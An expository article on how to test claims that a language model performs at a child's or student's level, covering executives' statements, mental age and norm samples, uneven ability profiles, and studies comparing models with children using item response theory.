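# Testing Claims That a Language Model Has Reached a Child's Level or Will Soon Pass It

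## Claims that a language model is at the level of a child

People often describe an artificial intelligence system's ability by comparing it to a human of a certain age or stage of schooling. They call one system a toddler and its successor a high-school student, or they say that the best systems of the day still fall short of a three-year-old. These are developmental-level claims, which place a system's ability at, above or below that of people of a given age or school stage. Psychologists have made similar claims about children for more than a century, based on tests. Most well-known claims of this kind about AI come from interviews and product launches, and the speakers rarely name a test.

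These claims are mostly about language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next; a chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its answers by repeating that step. Developers train the model on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. In 2025, training on mathematics and programming puzzles that a computer can mark automatically became a major stage of its own, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). A vision-language model also takes images as input, so a user can ask it about a photograph or a picture puzzle.

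### Claims that models have reached or passed a level

The best-known early case concerned LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a computer program, he would have thought it was "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". (Fortune (2022) later printed the second age as nine.) His comparison was an impression from conversation, and it was odd because few seven-year-olds know physics.

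Lemoine's larger belief was that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he hired a lawyer to defend the system's right to exist and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, after which Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. Google later fired him. Hundreds of his colleagues had also talked with LaMDA and come to a different conclusion, according to a New York Times report cited in Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*. Sentience is a separate question from developmental level. A high score on a reasoning test would not show that a system feels anything, and someone can claim that a system is at a child's level without having a view on whether it feels anything.

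In June 2024 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth's engineering school (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). According to Digital Trends, she said that GPT-3, from 2020, was "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and that GPT-4, from 2023, was "more like smart high-schooler intelligence". She expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When someone pressed her for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", or around the end of 2025 (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*).

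OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and advertised its "expert-level intelligence" in the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a briefing, saying that using the model felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert" (quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). Unlike Murati's forecast, Altman's description was not limited to specific tasks.

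Altman also said that GPT-4 had felt to him like a college student and GPT-3 like a high-school student, whom you ask a question and "maybe you get a right answer, maybe you'll get something crazy" (Philstar, 2025). So within fourteen months, two leaders of OpenAI had put GPT-3 at toddler level and at high-school level, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had put it at elementary-school level. Each label probably fits something about GPT-3, which could write a grammatical page on the French Revolution, as no toddler can, but could also produce nonsense that a teenager would have caught. But the labels range from about age two to about sixteen, which is too wide for any of them to count as a measurement.

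Most of the statements from 2026 no longer place models at a child's level. In February Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from the level of a "smart high school student" to that of a "smart college student" and were starting to do doctoral and professional work, and that they were further along in programming. In early September Altman said that "a kid growing up today will never be smarter than AI". IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's 'Ai Smarter Than Kids' Claim Sparks Backlash* (2026) places the remark at a G20-related technology meeting in North Carolina. Fortune (2025) reported that he had said much the same of his own expected child in January 2025.

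That same week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view "we're there", meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company itself made no such official claim. Brockman also told reporters he would leave it to the reader to decide whether the model qualified, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. His answer fairly reflects the lack of an agreed definition of AGI.

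### Claims that models fall short of children

Others made nearly the opposite claim in the same months. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports an interview with Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University who studies how children learn language. Frank said toddlers start to produce intelligible sentences after taking in about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". He is comparing how much language each learner needs, not what a toddler and a finished 2026 chatbot can say, and he called the industry's recent progress "amazing".

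*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which Frank also co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that children surpass today's best models at grounding language, or connecting words with the things they refer to. The paper introduces a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for comparing models, built around video filmed from a first-person viewpoint. *BabyVision*, which presents a collection of visual puzzles, reports that leading vision-language models failed at things three-year-olds do easily. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026) describes what today's AI is missing in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, with the help of three stories, about stone soup, a golem and a digital child.

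Claims that a language model is below a child's level need the same support as more favorable claims. "Below a three-year-old", like "PhD-level", has no clear meaning until someone names the ability, the test and the children who took it.

Both camps may be describing the same systems accurately. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "jagged intelligences". He said they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if a question was phrased in a certain way (Asianet Newsable, *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit*, 2026). Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, describes a model as at once "a genius polymath and a confused and cognitively challenged grade schooler". Such a system has an uneven profile, which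 means it is far above an age group on some abilities and far below it on others. Children have uneven profiles too, but usually much milder ones, so a single age can be a rough summary of a child. An average would not accurately describe such a model's performance on either olympiad problems or elementary mathematics.

### A level now, and a rate of improvement

Murati makes two claims, one about level and one about rate. The first is that a system performs, at a given time, as well as people of a certain age. The second is that each new system improves on the last by a certain amount and that this improvement will continue. Checking the first claim requires giving the model and the children the same test. Checking the second requires several dated measurements on one scale and some reason to think that whatever drove the past gains will continue.

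If a model's level is vague, any rate of progress calculated from it is unreliable too. Suppose a toddler is two years old, a high-school student sixteen and a college student twenty. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took under three calendar years, then covered fourteen years of human development by Murati's labels but only four by Altman's. Extrapolating from the two sets of labels would give very different forecasts for the same two models. The years are also probably not equal units. Two-year-olds and four-year-olds differ enormously on almost any test of language, while adults of thirty and thirty-two are hard to tell apart, so "years" of ability mean little in adulthood.

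A parent can be confident that a healthy toddler will one day be a teenager, because nearly all earlier toddlers became teenagers. An individual model does not develop that way. Once its developers have trained it, it is "kind of frozen", as Hassabis said in remarks reported in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Improvement comes with the next model, which engineers may build with more computing power, different data or a new method. The regular growth of children therefore gives no reason to expect the next improvement to come on schedule, or to expect progress to stop at an adult's level. Altman's prediction about today's children depends on progress continuing past that level.

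### Mental age and the norm sample

The habit of expressing ability as an age goes back to the French psychologist Alfred Binet and psychiatrist Théodore Simon. In 1904 Binet joined a commission that the education ministry had set up to decide whether children with learning difficulties should go to a special boarding school attached to an asylum. The commission needed a way to identify these children without relying on a teacher's opinion. In 1905 Binet and Simon published a series of short tasks in order of difficulty, and in their 1908 revision they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Three-year-olds, for instance, had to point to their nose, eyes and mouth.

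A test-taker's mental age is the age at which the typical person gets the same score. Suppose a vocabulary test has 40 words, and the median six-year-old knows 18 of them. A nine-year-old who also knows 18 has a mental age of six on that test. The original intelligence quotient was mental age divided by real age and multiplied by 100, which here gives 6/9 × 100, or about 67. Modern tests instead compare people with others of their own age. The nine-year-old still differs from a six-year-old with the same score, because the older child has lived three years longer, may know different words, and might have a mental age of ten on an arithmetic test.

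The conversion from 18 words to "six years" depends on the norm sample, the group of people whose results are used to interpret a test score. If the testers had drawn their six-year-olds from homes full of books, the median might have been 23, and 18 words would have corresponded to a lower mental age. Anyone who gives a children's test to a language model and reads an age off the table is assuming that 18 right answers mean the same thing for the model as for a child. The table doesn't support that assumption, because its norm sample is made up of children.

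The score is the result the tester records, here 18 out of 40. The construct is the ability the tester wants to measure, here knowledge of what words mean. A score can understate the ability, as when a child with poor hearing knows 30 of the words but scores 18. It can also overstate it, as when a child sees the list the night before, scores 35, and knows few of the words a week later. Karpathy's complaint about AI benchmarks in *2025 LLM Year in Review* concerns scores that overstate ability. Since a benchmark is a set of problems with checkable answers, a laboratory can train its model on very similar problems, and the score may then rise more than the ability does.

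Specifying what each claim is about also resolves some apparent disagreements. Hector Zenil of King's College London was tired of hearing that AI was about to reach PhD level, so he and his colleagues built a test for what they call superintelligence, which they define as flawless abstraction and prediction. He told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that newer models did worse on the test than their predecessors. That finding does not refute Altman, who was talking about how it feels to ask GPT-5 questions.

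### Stages, and school grades

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget worked with Simon in Paris as a young man, standardising reasoning tests. He grew more interested in the children's wrong answers than in their total scores, because children of about the same age tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. This interest led to his theory of stages. In his account, infants up to about two understand the world through movement and the senses. From two to seven, children use words and images but are easily misled by appearances. From about seven they reason logically about concrete things, and from eleven or twelve about abstract possibilities too. In his most famous task, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. A typical five-year-old says there is now more water, while a typical eight-year-old says the amount is the same and can explain why.

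Placing someone at a stage claims more than assigning them a mental age. It implies that they think in a characteristic way across many tasks, and that such ways of thinking appear in a fixed order. Later psychologists found that children's abilities develop less neatly than this, and that simpler versions of a task often reveal an ability years earlier. The phrase "toddler-level intelligence" draws on both ideas, so a listener cannot tell whether the speaker means that the model matches a toddler's overall score or that it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

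The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum said at an MIT symposium that AI's oldest dream, going back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, is a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child." That is a proposal for how to build a machine, but today's language models are not built that way.

School labels are even less precise. A doctorate certifies that someone finished a piece of research, and it has no norm sample. The biologist Claus Wilke, quoted by FlowingData, argues that a PhD requires tenacity, self-reflection and the ability to handle facts that few people have met or written about, but not exceptional intelligence. He thought the models of the time had only the tenacity. That judgement is now dated, at least for unfamiliar problems. In 2026, according to Nautilus, the amateur Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the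 main idea came from the model. Wilke's distinction is still useful because passing a graduate examination and carrying out research over five years are different constructs, and "PhD-level" could refer to either.

### What hangs on the claims

The labels affect how much people trust a system. Someone who has heard that a chatbot is an expert in any topic may not check its medical advice, as they would if they thought of it as a bright eight-year-old.

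Reuters' *Sam Altman Touts OpenAI's New GPT-5 As Expert-Level AI Assistant* (2025) estimated technology companies' investment in AI at $1 trillion and tied investors' hopes of a return to models performing at least as well as OpenAI said GPT-5 did. At GPT-5's launch, Altman spoke of having to invest in computing power "at an eye watering rate". Politicians also hear such descriptions of AI. When Altman said that children would never be smarter than AI, he was appearing alongside the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and arguing that countries should embrace the technology as they had electricity.

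These labels can badly mislead safety planning. Murati told her Dartmouth audience that capability and safety go together, because it is easier to tell a smarter system what not to do. If that were generally true, each step from toddler to PhD would be reassuring. OpenAI acted on a narrower judgment when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 to add stricter safeguards. It had judged the model highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity refers to finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. Engineers can test for that ability, which doesn't correspond to any age or school grade.

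## Stating the claim so that it can turn out false

Someone who says that a model is as smart as a seven-year-old could mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that it scores the same as a typical seven-year-old on a particular test. A stronger claim is that it resembles seven-year-olds across a range of abilities, with vocabulary, arithmetic and memory all at about that level. The strongest is that it solves problems, and perhaps learned to solve them, in the way seven-year-olds do. The weakest claim can easily be true of a model even if the other two are false.

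### Same score, same profile, same process

If the same-score claim is true, the model will again score close to the median for seven-year-olds on a new version of the test. A score typical of either five-year-olds or ten-year-olds would refute the claim, though the higher score would not if the speaker meant that the model is "at least as smart" as a seven-year-old.

The speaker has to name the test, because children may pass one test years before another that seems to measure the same ability. English-speaking children learn the plural rule by about age two. In the wug test, an adult shows a child a made-up creature called a wug, then two of them, and waits for the child to say "wugs". *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) points out that children don't answer reliably until first grade. A model that forms plurals correctly has therefore matched either a two-year-old or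 a six-year-old, depending on which evidence about children the speaker uses.

The same-profile claim predicts that each of the model's abilities falls within the ordinary range for seven-year-olds. One ability far outside that range counts against it, even if the average fits. Suppose a test has three parts worth 20 points each, and a typical seven-year-old gets 10 on every part. A model that gets 20, 8 and 2 has the same total but doesn't match the child's score on any part. The same problem arises in research on children with developmental conditions. Messer, Henry and Danielsson (2023), in *The Perfect Match!*, warn that children with equal mental ages may not be equal on any of the abilities that make up the score.

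The same-process claim predicts that the model will find the same items hard as seven-year-olds do and give the same wrong answers. This claim is false if the model matches seven-year-olds' total score but makes mistakes they hardly ever make. The claim can also cover the order in which the model acquires abilities, which *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) treats as a separate question from how well a model performs after training.

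Equal scores don't settle this question even between two people. *How do Children with Intellectual Disabilities Empathize* summarises two hypotheses that the psychologist Edward Zigler set out about children with intellectual disabilities. Under the first, these children pass through the same stages as other children, only more slowly. Under the second, their reasoning differs from that of younger children at the same developmental age. BCcampus' *Plan B*, a clinical textbook, describes a 14-year-old who scores at a 12-month level on a test for infants, and says the teenager is unlikely to function like a typical baby.

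Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, examined separate abilities as well as total scores. They built ten web-based tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test, and told models to behave like a child of a given age between 6 and 16. Most models still answered as well as they could. Detailed instructions about a child's vocabulary, memory and reasoning made the stronger commercial models behave more like the requested age, but changed their language more easily than their memory or visual reasoning. A model may therefore talk like a seven-year-old while its memory doesn't match that age. The reported ages need some caution because the researchers converted scores on their new tasks using existing age tables, which works only if the new items are as hard as those answered by the children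 whose scores produced the tables.

### From 36 right answers to an age of seven and a half

An age-equivalent score is a test score converted into a mental age, and a small example shows how much the conversion hides. Take an invented test of 40 arithmetic problems. The median score is 20 at age five, 30 at six, 35 at seven and 37 at eight. A model gets 36 right. That is halfway between 35 and 37, so its mental age is halfway between seven and eight:

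7 + (36 − 35) / (37 − 35) = 7.5 years

In this part of the scale each problem is worth six months, so one more right answer would raise the model's mental age to eight and one fewer would lower it to seven. Between ages five and six the median rises by ten problems, so each problem there is worth only about five weeks. A new model reported to have "gained a year" may therefore have answered either two or ten more problems correctly.

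On real tests too, equal gains in score can correspond to unequal gains in age equivalent. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives figures for the PPVT-III, a vocabulary test. A rise from 50 to 55 points increases the age equivalent by 4 months, from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months. A rise from 165 to 170 points increases it by 22 months, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months. Pearson, which publishes tests, says that nobody should add, subtract or average age equivalents.

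Luck affects the age equivalent more where fewer problems separate one year from the next. If the model has a 90% chance of solving each of the 40 problems, its score will vary from one version of the test to another with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.9 problems. It could easily get 34 next time, which converts to 6.8 years, or 38, which is above the highest score in the table.

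An age equivalent also leaves out how much children of one age differ. If scores at each age have a standard deviation of 5, a score of 36 is 1.2 standard deviations above the six-year-old median, and about 12% of six-year-olds reach it. An able six-year-old can therefore have a mental age of 7.5. BCcampus gives the real case of an eight-year-old whose vocabulary score converts to 6 years 10 months but is in the average range for eight-year-olds.

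In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist Thurstone wanted to abolish the idea of mental age because testers were using two definitions of it, and neither works for adults. The usual one gives 7.5 here. The other is the average age of the people who get a certain score. If testers examined equal numbers of five-, six-, seven- and eight-year-olds, the children scoring 36 would have an average age of about 7.2, and including older children would raise that average. Adults pose a further problem. If 40-year-olds score no higher on average than 16-year-olds, the same score corresponds to a mental age of both 16 and 40.

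Thurstone's remedy was to give a person's percentile within a named age group. The model in the example is at about the 88th percentile of six-year-olds, the 58th of seven-year-olds and the 42nd of eight-year-olds. The last two figures are rough because the maximum score is 40 and the older children's scores bunch up near it. Unlike a single age such as "seven and a half", percentiles show the overlap between ages and still make sense for adults.

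### Whether one scale fits a model at all

Percentiles fix the arithmetic for a single test, but they don't address the larger assumption behind "as smart as a seven-year-old" that a model's abilities are close enough in level for one age to describe them all.

In *Species of Mind*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models from that year, using material that psychologists had designed to trace how human reasoning develops. They published a revised version, *Profiles of Mind*, in July 2026. The main test has 85 items on analogies, logic, cause and effect, mathematics, mental rotation, paper folding and social judgement. Some results are below, in per cent correct.

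| Task | ChatGPT 5.0 | Gemini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek | Age 15 | Age 18 | University students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 90 | 88 | 79 | 66 | 46 | 57 | 70 |
| Algebra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 82 | 93 |
| Hypothesis testing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 56 | 71 |
| Verbal analogies | 83 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Picture matrices | 83 | 83 | 67 | 33 | 52 | 72 | 90 |
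| Visual and spatial | 75 | 67 | 42 | 25 | 58 | 62 | 74 |

DeepSeek's average is within four points of the university students', so a claim that it scores the same as they do would be nearly right. But DeepSeek solved every hypothesis-testing item and only a quarter of the visual and spatial ones, less than half the 15-year-olds' rate, so a claim that it has the same profile as the students would be badly wrong. ChatGPT's scores were less uneven. Demetriou and colleagues write that university students did better than the models on visual and spatial tasks, but ChatGPT scored 75% and the students 74%, which is effectively a tie.

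The models also resembled people in some ways. They did worse on the levels of the test that people find harder, and three of the four failed a puzzle that interleaves two number series, as most of the human participants did. Many of the scores are multiples of a sixth or a third, which suggests that each task had few items, so the difference between 67% and 83% could be a single answer. Newer versions of the models have also come out since. But the gap between DeepSeek's best and worst results is too large for any of this to explain.

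*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that a better test would not remove the problem. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and very bad at others. To give the system a single score, a tester has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. On this view, no list or weighting is the correct one, so any scheme will have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

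For example, DeepSeek averages 66% when all 14 tasks count equally, as they do in the table, which puts it just below a university student. If visual and spatial tasks counted for half of the average, which is a defensible choice for a robot, the same answers would give DeepSeek 47%, below the 15-year-olds' score of about 51%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI's patterns "strange intelligence". They use this distinction to caution both enthusiasts and sceptics. A high IQ score does not show that a system has the broad abilities that may go with such a score in people. A ridiculous mistake does not show that the system lacks broad abilities either, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that humans lack general intelligence.

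In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. A child who can solve one kind of word problem can usually solve the next kind, so a short test can indicate a broad ability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this prediction often fails for AI. She also notes that tests for humans rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet.

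Comparisons between models seem to contradict this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor, which gives each model one number, accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later group has only four models, so this finding is tentative.

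These figures are good evidence that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. Krakauer notes that this is partly because later models are better at nearly everything. But the figures don't show whether a model resembles a child of any age. For example, three models could have vocabulary at the level of ages 12, 15 and 18 and spatial reasoning at the level of ages 4, 5 and 6. One factor would account for all the differences between the models, yet each model's two abilities would be at least eight years apart.

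So the objection to a single overall age succeeds, at least for models with profiles like DeepSeek's. Claims about a single ability can still be meaningful. "This model does arithmetic problems as well as a typical seven-year-old" doesn't require weighting arithmetic against paper folding, and a teacher choosing a homework helper might well want to know it. Messer and colleagues similarly recommend comparing children who have very uneven profiles with others on one relevant ability instead of on general level. There is also some evidence that separate ability levels are informative about models. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a study in *Nature* uses an "ability profile" of each model to predict its performance on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers think that people disagree about whether AI can reason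 partly because the tests they use demand very different levels of the same abilities.

Narrowing a claim from "intelligence" to "arithmetic" may not be enough, because ability in arithmetic could turn out to be just as uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect surprising errors within domains as well as between them. Whoever makes the claim should choose an ability narrow enough that success on some items predicts success on the rest, and should check that it does. One way to check is with item response theory, which predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

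### A template for a testable claim

A claim that can turn out false has six parts. The example continues the invented arithmetic test.

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Exact version, form of the questions, tools, number of attempts | One named version, typed questions, no calculator or code, one attempt |
| Ability | One ability, as narrow as the evidence | Solving one-step arithmetic problems |
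| Test | Name, version, and whether the items are new | Twenty new, equally hard versions of the 40-problem test |
| Age group | Who the children were and how many | 300 seven-year-olds who answered the same problems |
| Margin | How close counts as equal | Average within one problem of the children's median of 35 |
| Refuting result | The outcome that would make the speaker withdraw the claim | An average below 34 or above 36 |

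A margin of one problem would be too narrow for a single version of the test, because luck alone moves the score by about two problems. Averaging over twenty versions cuts that to about 0.4. A margin of two problems would be easier to meet, but it would include the eight-year-old median of 37, so meeting it would no longer distinguish the two ages.

A same-profile claim needs a test for each ability, and its margin is harder to set. Suppose the claim required the model to fall within the middle 90% of seven-year-olds on each of ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, about 65% of real seven-year-olds would fail. The true figure would be lower because the abilities are related, but the speaker should still find out how many children pass before applying the rule to a model. A same-process claim has to be refuted by evidence about errors. For example, the model's most common wrong answers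 could be ones that fewer than one child in twenty gave.

People tend to leave out the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and found only modest attention to the model itself and much less to the evaluation environment. The settings can decide the result. Demetriou and colleagues also used a puzzle in which every row and column of a grid must contain a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross, and the test-taker works out which shape is missing. When ChatGPT received the puzzles in a PDF file, it solved 25% of the simplest kind, against 46% for five-year-olds and 87% for eight-year-olds. It solved all the puzzles when the researchers gave it screenshots, so the claim that ChatGPT was below a five-year-old at simple shape puzzles was true only with the PDF.

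## Comparing a model with real children

To say that a model is at the level of a seven-year-old, someone needs seven-year-olds' answers to the same questions. *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a language model, had no answers from children. It tested LaMDA, the Google system that Blake Lemoine had compared to a child of seven or eight. The researchers rewrote twelve classic developmental psychology experiments as conversations, ran each one ten times and had coders score the answers from 0 to 5. When they asked LaMDA to pick out the "Zerpdas", objects that set off a machine, it named a bright blue wig. LaMDA averaged 4.33 in social and moral understanding, 2.91 in perception, 2.86 in theory of mind (working out what other people think) and 1.34 in causal reasoning.

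The scale compares LaMDA with an ideal child. Kosoy and colleagues gave a 5 for completely correct answers and treated that as a child's level, but real children often fail such tasks. If 70% of four-year-olds pass a task, a model that passes in seven runs out of ten has matched them, yet it gets a 3. Some of the original experiments measured how long babies looked at a scene, and Kosoy and colleagues turned these into questions about what LaMDA preferred. They call one of its results strikingly poor compared with five-month-olds', even though the babies didn't have to answer questions.

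DevBench, a 2024 benchmark, includes children's and adults' answers to seven language tasks, so researchers could compare which wrong answers people and models chose. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEVANTE-bench* that such earlier work lacked data spanning both ages and tasks. If one group of children does better on a vocabulary test than another group does on a grammar test, the vocabulary test may be easier, or the first group may be more able. LEVANTE-bench, which appeared in June 2026, reduces this problem because the project that supplies its data usually gives all the tasks to the same children.

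### Choosing the tasks and the children

The Learning Variability Network Exchange, or LEVANTE, measures the development of children aged 2 to 12 in several countries. *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)* (Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team chose the project's tests. They looked for short, free tests that suit different cultures and a wide range of ages, preferably with existing norms. They also wanted tests to be reliable, so that a child who takes one twice gets similar scores, and valid, so that the scores reflect the intended ability. Few tests met every condition, so the team shortened or changed many, in effect creating new tests. Old norms don't carry over to a changed test, so the project needed new answers from children.

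A claim about developmental level also requires a test on which children's scores rise with age. If six-year-olds and ten-year-olds did equally well, a model's score could not show which age group it matched. LEVANTE reports that pilot scores on its nine core tasks rose with age as expected among children aged 5 to 12.

Tan and colleagues took all their data on children from LEVANTE. The data covered 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 were in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The children had given 309,108 answers, about 200 each. Reusing open data saves money and lets other people check the result, but it ties the comparison to whoever took part. The Colombian children did the tasks at school, the Canadians in a laboratory and the Germans at home. LEVANTE warns against comparing the average scores of its sites, because they recruited and tested children in different ways.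 Two-thirds of the children in the pooled data are Colombian, so a "typical seven-year-old" in that data might score differently from a typical seven-year-old in Ontario.

Tan and colleagues used six of the tasks, all multiple-choice.

| Task | What each item asks | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Identify or compare numbers, do arithmetic, work with fractions | 25% |
| Matrix reasoning | Choose the picture that completes a 3×3 pattern | 25% |
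| Theory of mind | Answer a question about the beliefs or feelings of people in a story | 25–50% |
| Mental rotation | Choose the shape that is a turned copy of another, not its mirror image | 50% |
| Sentence understanding | Choose the picture that fits a sentence | 25% |
| Vocabulary | Choose the picture that fits a word | 25% |

### Giving both the same items

The researchers tested vision-language models from five open families, which anyone can download, and three commercial models. The open families were Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA. Their models ranged in size from 256 million to 38 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The commercial models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so a weak result in this study may not hold for the best current models.

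Each model received an item's text and pictures with the options labelled by letter. The researchers ran every item at least ten times and shuffled the options between runs, because some models favour one position. In preliminary trials, three models with special training in spatial reasoning all scored 59% on mental rotation, slightly above guessing, but a preference for one answer position would also have produced that score. Task demands, such as following the prompt, affect scores too. The smallest Qwen model got between 48% and 84% of the vocabulary items right, depending on the wording of the instructions.

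The models and the children also did not get quite the same items. The main results for the models come from the English version, while most of the children live in Colombia and took the tasks in Spanish. Translation can make an item harder or easier. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that in MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in many languages, an average of 48% of the items differed significantly in difficulty for language models from their English versions. Tan and colleagues also ran the models in German and Spanish. The scores correlated highly with the English ones, though many models did worse on vocabulary.

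Even when a model and a child answer identical items, either may never have encountered the material being tested. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the LEVANTE vocabulary task to a model that had learned words from 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The model got 48% right, partly because many of the words never came up in the video. Its score depends both on how well it learns and on which words it had a chance to learn.

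### Scoring with item response theory

Counting right answers works for the models, which were all given every item, but not for the children, who were given different ones. LEVANTE's tests are adaptive, so the computer chooses items to suit each child's estimated ability. A ten-year-old may get fractions while a five-year-old gets number recognition, and both may answer 60% correctly.

Item response theory puts these two children on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each child an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

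P(correct) = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

The chance of a correct answer is 0.50 when a child's ability equals the item's difficulty, 0.73 when it is one unit higher, and 0.88 when it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. If two children each get six items out of ten right, the one who had the harder items receives the higher ability estimate, θ.

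LEVANTE's scoring also accounts for guessing. On an item with four options, a child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.63, of answering correctly.

Tan and colleagues then used θ and δ to estimate how every child would have done on every item, including items the child never saw. The children's accuracy in the comparison is therefore partly a prediction, and a wrong δ would distort it. *When Your Ruler Is Wrong* (Xiao, 2026) describes how large such errors were in LEVANTE's early scoring. The 342 items of its mathematics task shared only 23 difficulty values, so the computer treated many unequal questions as equally hard. The team later recalculated the difficulties and rescored 2,657 children across four tasks. In matrix reasoning, the correlation between ability and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50, which suggests that the new scores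 are better. In mental rotation, the average child's ability estimate moved by nearly two units. If a child has an estimated 50% chance of answering an item correctly, an upward shift of two units raises that estimate to 88%. Matching a model to children's scores before the correction could therefore have given a badly wrong age.

### Accuracy and difficulty

Larger models were more accurate on LEVANTE-bench. Models did relatively well in vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every item in the analysis correctly. They did poorly in matrix reasoning, and all of them scored close to chance (50%) in mental rotation. In preliminary trials with smaller models, no wording of the prompt reliably raised mental rotation scores above chance. Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks can do this task well. The paper's subtitle includes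 the phrase "smarter than a 5th grader", but the researchers sensibly don't convert any model's score into an age or a grade.

Accuracy alone can show only whether a model scores the same as children. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, which presents a set of visual tasks for young children, reports 96% accuracy for five-year-olds and 52% for the best 7-billion-parameter model, even after extra training. The large gap is good evidence that this small model is below five-year-olds on these tasks. But we can't tell from the two totals whether the model fails the items that children find hardest.

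Tan and colleagues therefore also compared difficulty, first asking whether the same tasks were hard for models and children. They mostly were, and the more accurate models resembled children more closely. To see how close a match to expect, the researchers repeatedly split the children into two random halves and correlated one half's accuracy on the six tasks with the other's. Even the commercial models matched children less closely than the two halves matched each other, apparently because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation. With only six tasks, two unusual scores can lower a correlation a great deal, so this result is better evidence about models' performance on those two tasks than about their abilities in general.

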